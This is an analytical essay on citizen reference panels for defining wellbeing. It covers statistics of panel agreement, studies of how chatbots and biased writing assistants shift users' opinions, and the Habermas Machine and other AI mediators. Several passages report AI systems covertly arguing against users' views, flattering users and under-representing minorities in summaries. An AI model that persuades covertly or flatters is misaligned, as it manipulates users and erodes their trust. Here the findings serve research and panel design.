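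A change of opinion that fades after the weekend wasn't necessarily a mistake. Panelists may have forgotten the evidence, or gone back to friends and news sources that favoured their old opinion. They may also have agreed at the time because the group did. A company could check by sending former panelists the briefing and their recorded reasons a year later and asking for their verdict again. Someone who then returns to the panel's verdict had probably forgotten the arguments. If many reread their own reasons and no longer find them convincing, the verdict deserves less weight.

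Former members could also help explain why a new panel disagrees with an old one. If they now agree with the new panel, public opinion has probably shifted, and chatbots could be one cause. If they still hold their original view, the two panels may have had different kinds of members. This test is imperfect because serving on a panel may have made their opinions less likely to change than other people's.

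### How much overlap is a lot?

Suppose two panels each choose five indicators of wellbeing from the same list of 20, and three of their choices match. To judge how strongly the panels agree, we need to know how many matches to expect by chance.

If both panels picked at random, each of the first panel's five indicators would have a 5 in 20 chance of being on the second panel's list, so the average overlap would be 5 × 5/20 = 1.25. There are 15,504 ways to choose five items from 20, and counting those that share a given number with the first panel's list gives the following chances:

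| Shared indicators | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,003 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 6,825 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 4,550 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 1,050 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 75 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 | less than 0.01% |

If the panels chose at random, they would share three or more picks about 7% of the time and four or more about 0.5% of the time. An overlap of four would be strong evidence that their choices weren't random.

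We wouldn't expect panels to choose at random, though, because some items are obviously popular. If every panel would pick health, safety and having enough money, two panels share three indicators before any discussion. If each then picks two more at random from the remaining 17, the chance of at least four matches rises from 0.5% to about 23%. Unpopular items have a similar effect. If ten of the 20 are too dull or obscure for any panel to consider, the average overlap doubles to 2.5, and three or more matches occur half the time. An organiser could therefore make agreement look impressive by padding the list with such items.

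The calculation can also understate agreement. If one panel picks "often feels lonely" and the other picks "has someone to confide in", the two items count as different, although the panels may have had the same concern. A panel's sixth choice may also have missed the list by one vote. Publishing the votes for all 20 items would let readers see these near misses.

A better comparison uses what members thought before they talked. The company could ask all the members of both panels to choose five indicators privately on arrival, then have a computer shuffle the members into two panels thousands of times and record how much the two top fives overlap each time. This shows how much overlap to expect just because some indicators were already popular. If the real panels overlap more than the shuffled ones, something in the meetings made their choices more alike. The cause could be good arguments,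 or a facilitator or expert whom both panels heard.

### Rating the same lives again

When panels meet years apart, their verdicts may differ because the lives around them have changed. Anchoring vignettes remove that source of difference by having every panel rate the same short descriptions of people on the same scale. One might describe a woman of 34 who lives alone, talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening, sees a friend once a month and has a sister who would come if she were ill. If the first panel gives her 4 out of 10 and the next gives her 6, the difference must come from the panels, because the description is the same.

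Apart from chance differences between panels, there are two possible explanations. The second panel may judge her life just as the first did but score more generously, so that its 6 means what the first panel's 4 meant. Or it may value her life differently, for example because its members count the chatbot as companionship. In the first case the company only needs to adjust the scale, but in the second it has to decide whether to accept a new standard.

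The ratings alone can't separate a change in what the panel values from a change in how it uses the scale. Suppose a rating is the value the panel sees in a life plus an amount that depends on how generously it uses the scale. A rise of 2 could come from either part or from both. Adding vignettes doesn't help, because ten vignettes give ten changes in ratings but leave eleven unknowns (ten possible changes in value and one in generosity). Survey researchers who use vignettes to compare groups usually get round this by assuming that everyone sees the same thing in each description. A company can't assume that, because it wants to find out whether people still see the same thing.

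The pattern across vignettes can still help distinguish more generous scoring from a change in values. If ratings rise by 2 for everyone, including a man with back pain who has never used a chatbot, generosity is the simpler explanation, though panelists may have come to expect less of life in general. If ratings rise only for people who use chatbots, a change in values is more likely. A change in order is stronger evidence of this, since more generous scoring across the whole scale can't move the woman from below the man to above him. But small reversals happen by chance. In the Karimi study, two of the severe health states swapped places after discussion, but their averages were never more than 0.09 apart.

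Even a large reversal could instead occur because panelists reading the same text now imagine a different chatbot. In 2026 a panelist might picture the woman typing to a program that forgets her, and in 2029 to one that remembers her sister's name. Stein and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in research on health values, where unstable answers may come from a poor instrument or from preferences that are still forming.

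From recorded reasons, the company can learn what a number meant to the people who gave it. A panelist who says that the woman is lonely but coping, and that 6 is about right for coping, is using the scale differently from one who says that she has company every evening. Group discussion seems to be a good way to collect these reasons. In *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life*, a pilot with students in northern Germany, deliberation showed promise for drawing out the reasons behind people's values, and it let participants agree on what the wording of the scale meant. A company could also use discussion to ask each panel what it pictured when it read a vignette and what would have to change in the woman's life to raise or lower her score by one point. If the first panel says "another friend" and the second says "a better chatbot", they disagree about more than how to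 use the scale.

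## Experiments on how AI changes the people who would serve

If a panel in 2029 rates the woman who uses a chatbot every night higher than a panel did in 2026, chatbots may have changed the panelists' views. How much of the difference this could explain depends on how many people use chatbots and how much chatbots change their views.

### How many panelists would be users

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. According to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 24% use chatbots every day and 51% don't use them at all. One in ten adults use them for emotional support, and fewer for companionship.

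A random panel of 33, the size of the one in Kerava, would on average have 16 members who use chatbots, eight who use them daily and three who turn to them for emotional support. The chance that nobody on the panel uses them for emotional support is about 3%. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a higher figure for a broader question, with 27% of American adults who are online using AI for emotional or social purposes.

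Chatbot use depends heavily on age. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that adults under 30 are twice as likely as the average adult to get emotional support from one. Organisers who balance a panel by age will therefore partly balance it by chatbot use. But even non-users have had some contact with AI, since six in ten adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

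Few people in the Pew survey thought chatbots had affected their happiness or relationships. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that people are poor judges of how AI influences them.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant whose suggested continuations consistently favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant favouring social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

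Most participants didn't notice their assistant's bias. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them found its suggestions unbalanced, and only 30% of those whose assistant disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues asked for people's earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant could already have affected how they remembered them. A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people, the second of which fixed this by recording opinions weeks in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people who wrote about standardised tests in schools with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The roughly 30% who accepted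 none of its suggestions also shifted towards its position. A fixed list of the same arguments had less effect. The second experiment found similar shifts on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking.

Telling people about the bias didn't help, whether researchers told them before or after they wrote. This weakens the case for showing panelists how chatbots affect users and then asking whether they stand by their verdict, because they may sincerely say yes. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

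In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions, and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions. AI suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of looking for their own. They still felt in full control because they could have changed any word.

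These assistants were designed to favour one side, which ordinary ones are not supposed to do. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shifts would have lasted until a panel met.

### Persuasion in conversation

Conversations with AI can change people's opinions for at least a few weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, then a widely used model, remained.

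The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving the models information about the user increased persuasion by less than one point.

But the participants had agreed to discuss whatever issue the researchers gave them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation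 at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the difference would have been about 1 percentage point after the eight weeks and 21 after the conversation.

The quiet chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up a basic income. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned one. If those people's views didn't change at all, the others' views moved by 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still very little. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

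A side experiment had a larger effect. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a favourable view of it with some of them. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot can apparently have a moderately lasting influence if the subject comes up.

Warnings work better against open persuasion than against writing assistants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot had instructions to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and people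 argued back more.

But the chatbot in that experiment was correcting economic misconceptions, so the warning also helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Panelists who hear a stern briefing about AI influence might likewise dismiss something true they had learned from a chatbot. Both of these warnings also came before the conversation, whereas panelists would hear theirs after months or years of using AI.

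### Advice and agreement

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative British sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, which is closer to an evening chat about someone's day than political persuasion is, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with about 60% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

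Right after talking to the chatbot, participants who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how either would have fared without one.

For a reference panel, the more interesting result is that so many people acted on a chatbot's advice. The trial didn't measure whether they also changed their minds about what a good life is, and response shift could have hidden such a change in the wellbeing questionnaires. Younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, so the same exposure may affect some panelists more than others.

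Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with people. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often described the models that gave those answers as objective or fair. The researcher Cheng worries that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, though such friction can be good for a relationship (Stanford University, 2026).

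If a chatbot agrees both with users who count it as company and with users who don't, their opinions may drift apart while the average stays the same. This would make the panel more divided without biasing it. But people who talk to a chatbot every evening presumably like doing so, so with them the chatbot would mostly be agreeing with favourable views of the habit.

### From political opinions to ideas of a good life

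No published study appears to have tested whether AI changes what people think makes a life go well. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest, and its title is its main finding. But moral values largely concern how people should treat each other, so someone could become stricter about lying without changing her mind about how many friends a person needs.

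Another experiment, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, is closer to what the company's raters do. People looked at 12 faces, judged whether they were more happy or more sad overall, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their own answer about a third of the time. Working with a biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased. This is a reason not to let raters see the model's score before they give theirs, although the experiment tested how people read emotion in faces and not how much they think sadness matters.

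AI may change people's views on wellbeing criteria less than their political opinions. The models in the British experiments persuaded people mainly with factual claims, and facts alone can't settle whether friendship matters more than peace of mind. People also know loneliness from their own lives, so their views on it may be firmer than their views on a basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because few Americans have a firm opinion on it.

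Indicators are probably easier to influence than criteria, because they depend on facts. A chatbot might tell a panelist that most people who talk to it every night also see friends every week. She may then vote to drop nightly use as a sign of loneliness, even if the claim is false and she cares about loneliness as much as ever.

The evening talks themselves may be an exception in the other direction, because they are a new habit and many people won't have a settled opinion about them. Someone who tells a chatbot about her day also gives it a chance to influence her every night, which participants in the basic income experiment rarely did. It seems reasonable to guess that general criteria such as not being lonely are fairly safe from this influence and that judgements about chatbots are the least safe, but the experiments don't provide a number for either.

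### When panelists start talking to each other

AI's influence on individuals might fade when they hear from others who haven't had the same exposure to it, but the evidence is thin. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared groups whose members first reflected on the issue with an AI guide, groups that did a static version of the exercise, and groups that did neither. From start to finish, members' opinions moved by about the same amount (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79) and in the same direction in all three. The AI guide only made people's opinions move earlier, before the discussion began.

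This suggests that preparing with AI doesn't have to change the conclusion a group reaches. But the guide was meant to help people think and didn't push them towards one side, so the experiment can't show that discussion removes a bias people already have.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants first talked to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or stayed balanced, and then discussed the same issue with another person by text. Participants whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more. Those whose chatbot supported them used more agreeable language with the other person. If this also holds in larger groups, panelists used to flattering chatbots might be pleasant but slow to challenge each other.

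Discussion could also make a small shift in opinion matter more. In the online jury experiment, it strengthened the view that most jurors already held. Suppose chatbots raised the share of the public who count the evening talks as company from 45% to 55%, a rise as large as the one Jakesch and colleagues found for social media. The chance that a random panel of 33 starts with a majority who count the talks as company would then rise from about 28% to about 72%. If discussion usually strengthens the initial majority, this ten-point change would reverse the most likely verdict.

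The half of the public that doesn't use chatbots may provide some protection, because a panel chosen by lottery will nearly always include plenty of non-users who can object. Researchers could test this fairly simply by letting a biased chatbot influence some members of each group, leaving the others alone, and seeing which way each group's views shift.

### Contributions written with AI

Panelists may also submit a chatbot's opinions without adopting them. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as they shifted people's answers in the survey afterwards. One participant in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post. The effect was strongest among people who finished quickly, so it was partly due to convenience.

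A statement written with AI can therefore misrepresent its author even if the author's views have hardly changed. Readers may also get the wrong impression, which *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats as a distortion separate from changes in the wording. The paper notes that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text.

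The problem is most serious for panels that meet online or ask members to write at home. If 20 of 33 members use the same assistant to explain why one close friend is enough, their explanations may sound alike although their reasons differ. The company would see strong agreement and might base its rating instructions on it. The recorded reasons would also be of little use to a later panel if a chatbot had supplied them.

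Organisers can avoid much of this by asking for reasons aloud, or on paper in the meeting room. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Panel members could do the same, which fits well with collecting private answers on arrival. None of the experiments tested whether writing first prevents the influence, though, and an online organiser would have to take members' word that they had done so.

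### A larger panel can be more confidently wrong

Suppose panelists rate the woman's life from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and chatbots have raised 60% of their ratings by 0.5 points. The panel's mean rating will be too high by an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, whatever the panel's size. But the standard error will fall from about 0.35 (2/√33) with 33 people to about 0.12 (2/√300) with 300.

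| Panel size | Bias | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the unshifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.3 | 0.35 | ±0.68 | 86% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.12 | ±0.23 | 26% |

Without the shift, both chances would be 95%. With it, the small panel's interval still usually contains the right answer because it is so wide. The large panel's result looks much more precise, but its interval usually misses the right answer.

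The 60% and the 0.5 points are invented. But 0.5 points here is a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the effect of the first writing assistants.

| Who has shifted | Size of the shift, borrowed from | Shift in points | Bias in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbot users (49%) | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion (0.034 SD) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| People who get emotional support from chatbots (10%) | One openly persuasive conversation (0.36 SD) | 0.72 | 0.07 |
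| Daily users (24%) | One openly persuasive conversation (0.36 SD) | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| All chatbot users (49%) | A biased writing assistant (about 0.2 SD) | 0.4 | 0.20 |

In every scenario the bias is smaller than 0.35, the standard error for 33 people. So if a single panel of ordinary size gets the rating wrong, chance in who was selected is probably a bigger reason than the effect of chatbots. This would change if the company averaged the results of many panels or retrained its model on ratings from thousands of people. It could also change if years of chatbot use have a much larger effect than the experiments found after minutes or weeks.

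### Comparing users with non-users

A single panel is far too small to detect a shift by comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't. If the standard deviation is 2, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2²/0.5² ≈ 250 people in each group. A panel with 20 users and 13 non-users would detect that difference only about 11% of the time, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence that the groups are the same.

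The company could instead survey about 500 members of the public and ask them to rate the same descriptions of people that the panel rates. A random sample of that size would be enough because chatbot users and non-users are about equally common. If the company were interested in people who get emotional support from chatbots, it would need a sample of about 1,400, because only one in ten respondents would be in that group.

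Even a large survey can mislead, because users differ from non-users in other ways. In the Pew survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Suppose chatbots have no influence, but younger people rate the woman at 6 and older people rate her at 5, perhaps because younger people are more used to keeping in touch through a screen. If half the sample is under 50, about 67% of the ChatGPT users will be, compared with about 37% of the rest. The users' average will then be 5.67 and everyone else's 5.37, a gap of 0.3 due entirely to age.

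The company can correct for age by comparing users and non-users of the same age, but correcting for why people started using chatbots is harder. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else, and they may judge the woman's life differently because they know what loneliness is like. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots. People who find the idea unappealing would probably have rated the evening talks low anyway.

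Heavy and light users differ for similar reasons, since a favourable opinion can lead to heavy use as easily as result from it. In the AI Security Institute's trial, experienced users were also more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice. Use may have made them more trusting, or they may have been more trusting from the start.

Random assignment avoids these problems. The company could pay some willing non-users, chosen at random, to talk to a chatbot every evening for two months, and have everyone rate the same descriptions before and after. Measuring people twice also means the experiment needs fewer of them, about 130 in each group if the first and second ratings correlate at 0.7. But the result would apply only to people willing to take part, and about seven in ten non-users say they are unlikely to use chatbots in the next year. A two-month experiment also can't reproduce the effects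 of three years of habitual use.

A slower alternative is to collect ratings now from people who don't use chatbots. About a fifth of non-users told Pew that they might well start within a year. In 2029 the company could check whether those who started had raised their ratings more than those who didn't. The two groups would still differ in whatever led some people to start, but the company would have ratings from both groups from before anyone started.

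## AI-drafted consensus statements: experiments and audits

AI could influence even a panel of people who had never used a chatbot if the organisers had a language model write up the panel's conclusions. Organisers have good reason to use one. In four days, 33 people may produce hundreds of notes and comments, and somebody has to turn them into a consensus statement, a text offered as the group's shared view and put to its members for approval.

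The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by reasoning together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

### How the Habermas Machine works

The system combines two language models. One writes draft statements. The other, called the reward model, predicts how much a particular person would agree with a draft. Members usually work in groups of five and never talk to each other. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

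1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. The first model writes 16 candidate statements based on the group's opinions.
3. The reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
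6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and members rank those too.
8. Members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule, the Schulze method, that prevents a majority from losing because its votes are split among nearly identical drafts. Suppose three of five members think an evening with a chatbot doesn't count as company, two think it does, and the model writes three versions of the majority's view and one of the minority's. If each member voted for one draft, the majority could split its votes three ways, and the minority's draft would win by two votes to one.

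Each stage therefore has two elections, a simulated one based on the reward model's predictions of how members would vote, and a real one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers members' preferences over the drafts instead of asking for them. Members see only the drafts that win a simulated election, so if the predictions are wrong, the draft they would have liked best may be eliminated before anyone reads it.

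### Compared with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators'), but members still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length.

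A group of 155 people who had not taken part found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

This is a modest advantage over beginners. A professional facilitator who had listened to a panel for four days might do much better than someone given the job minutes earlier. Preference is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a member may prefer a well-written statement that leaves out her main point.

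The critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the machine that had been given the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. This second group ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

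No outside team appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with human mediators.

### How opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. If four of five members agree that taxes are too high and one disagrees, the group scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

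Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement didn't change, so the statements had an effect that reading other people's views did not. But these people couldn't question or answer each other either, so the experiment can't show whether the machine brings people together better than a conversation would. Opinions also converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so having a mediator may matter more than whether it is an AI.

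The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people selected to match the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions, without expert witnesses. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinions shifted in a consistent direction across groups on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
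| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The groups may have shifted in the same direction because the better arguments won in each one, or because the machine steered them. Tessler and colleagues tested for steering by checking whether people moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model didn't explain the shifts. But the estimate was positive, at 0.11, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.26, so some steering remains possible. The test also measured only whether a statement leaned for or against a position, so it would miss a change in the reasons given or in what members took a word like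 "company" to mean.

A better test would have given half the groups human mediators on the same questions. This matters because a company may run two reference panels at once to see how stable their verdicts are. If both use the same AI mediator, they may agree because of the mediator, and the company would mistake that agreement for stability.

### Whose views get left out

The machine's statements represented minority opinions fairly well by the researchers' own measure. They used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated the weight of minority opinions in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. It seems the weight rose because minority members objected to the initial statements and the machine revised them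 in response.

Even so, majorities gained support in 29% to 32% of rounds and minorities in only 20% to 26%. We also learn little about people's reasons from their position on a line. Two people can both deny that a chatbot is company, one because it can't drive her to hospital and the other because it never disagrees with him. A statement could give their side full weight without mentioning either reason.

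The results look worse when a model summarises far more opinions at once and nobody can object. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and several sizes of Qwen3. To study minority opinions, the team collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. The team asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes as holding a minority opinion.

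Every model's summaries represented these people less well than they represented the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores. When the team split the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

People who felt they were in a minority didn't necessarily hold unusual opinions. For example, one person valued AI as a place to talk about PTSD without being judged and felt alone and unsupported, but many others had also written about AI as a source of support. The team also used software to identify unusual opinions, and most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Of the people in at least one of these two minorities, fewer than one in ten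 were in both.

The scores came from a small AI judge that the team had trained on 3,600 people's assessments of summaries. When the team tested it on another 900 people's assessments, its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.48, which is moderate but higher than for any general-purpose model. According to the paper, people who felt they were in a minority often wrote with less confidence or clarity. The judge may therefore give vague opinions low scores even when the summary covers them. The audit also did not include summaries written by people, who may overlook hesitant contributors too.

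These findings don't contradict those of Tessler and colleagues, who studied groups of five whose members could object. Together they suggest that a critique round is worth keeping, and that a company should be especially careful when using a model to summarise comments from thousands of users. Such a summary might miss people like the evening talkers who feel awkward about their habit.

### Critics of the Habermas Machine

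The most basic objection is that the machine optimises approval. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine can't end with the finding that people's positions are irreconcilable, because a round without an agreed statement counts as a failure. Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement but didn't think they had to reach it. Volpe, as cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), similarly argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

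In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply that common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Organisers could instruct the model to write this way, but the simulated election would still favour the draft with the broadest predicted support, which may be a vague one rather than an honest account of a dispute. They themselves warn that in large groups, optimising for endorsement might lead to short, bland statements.

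A reference panel needs specific statements. Engineers can't rate a conversation against "people need others in their lives", even though everyone can approve it. "Everyone needs one person who would notice within a day if they were ill" is much more useful, but some panel members will reject it.

Some evidence of this trade-off comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents write opinions and rank statements on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten of the site's discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users relative to a simple summary, and rated how specific it was from 1 to 5.

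| Method | Represents users better than the simple summary (first judge / second judge) | Specific enough to act on (first judge / second judge) |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own method, with agents ranking statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| A single model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific. The first judge's results strongly support this, but the second judge found the specific statement nearly as representative as the less specific one. Neither result includes users' own ratings.

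Critics also object that the machine removes exchange between people. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods who speak only to a machine, and doubts that this should be called deliberation. He adds that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether members came to trust or respect each other.

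The 2026 essay accepts that something may be lost, but argues that working in private protects people from social pressure. It reports that participants almost never felt pushed towards a view. It leaves open whether a good proposal needs trust and empathy.

The loss seems serious for a panel on wellbeing, because discussion can expose an adaptive preference when members meet someone who has what they have given up on. If a widower describes how his friends took turns sitting with him after his wife died, an evening talker may reconsider what she wants from company. With the Habermas Machine, she might see his story only as half a sentence in a group statement, or not at all. Organisers could avoid much of this by holding the discussion in person and using the model only to draft the statement, which a facilitator then edits. Tessler and colleagues suggest such an arrangement. Enríquez, Pei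 and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, also want AI to help people reflect and to summarise what they say, without drawing conclusions for them.

Palomo Hernández further objects that the machine optimizes for people's existing preferences, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to want. This is only partly right, since many participants did change their minds. But the reward model predicts a member's vote from what she has written so far, so it can't account for a good argument from another member that would have changed her vote.

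It may also predict some people's votes less accurately than others'. The 2026 essay warns that language models can misread people who write in non-standard English, and says that people over 65 were under-represented in the machine's training data. Older people are also the least likely to use chatbots. On a reference panel, the machine might therefore be worst at predicting the votes of the members least influenced by chatbots. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions and letting them correct mistakes, which would be practical with 33 people.

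### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can produce several statements instead of one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method that returns a short list of statements and guarantees a form of proportional representation. The method uses a language model to predict how much a given person would like a given statement, and to write the statement that a group of a given size would like best.

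With 33 panelists and five statements, each statement should represent 33/5 = 6.6 people, so in practice six or seven. The method first looks for a statement that seven panelists would all rate as highly as possible. It matches the statement to the seven who like it most and sets them aside. Then it repeats the search among the other 26, and continues until it has matched everyone to one of five statements.

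Suppose seven members think that evening talks count as company, and all seven would rate the same possible statement at least 8 out of 10. Because the group is larger than 6.6, the method must represent it. At least one of the seven must then get a statement she would rate 8 or higher.

This is because all seven are available until the method sets the first of them aside, so it could choose the statement they all rate at least 8. It would choose a different statement only if everyone matched to that one rated it at least as highly as the least enthusiastic of the seven rates the shared statement. The first of the seven to be set aside is matched to the chosen statement, so she must rate it at least 8.

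The guarantee doesn't cover the other six, who may get statements they like less. Fish and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible to meet a stronger guarantee, under which no such group could find a statement that all its members preferred to the ones they got. A group of only six has no guarantee at all. The three or so panelists who get emotional support from a chatbot would be too few even if they all agreed, because the organisers would need 11 statements for a group of three to qualify.

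In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected opinions from 100 Americans and produced five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is an impressive result for a divisive subject, although many people already know what they think about abortion.

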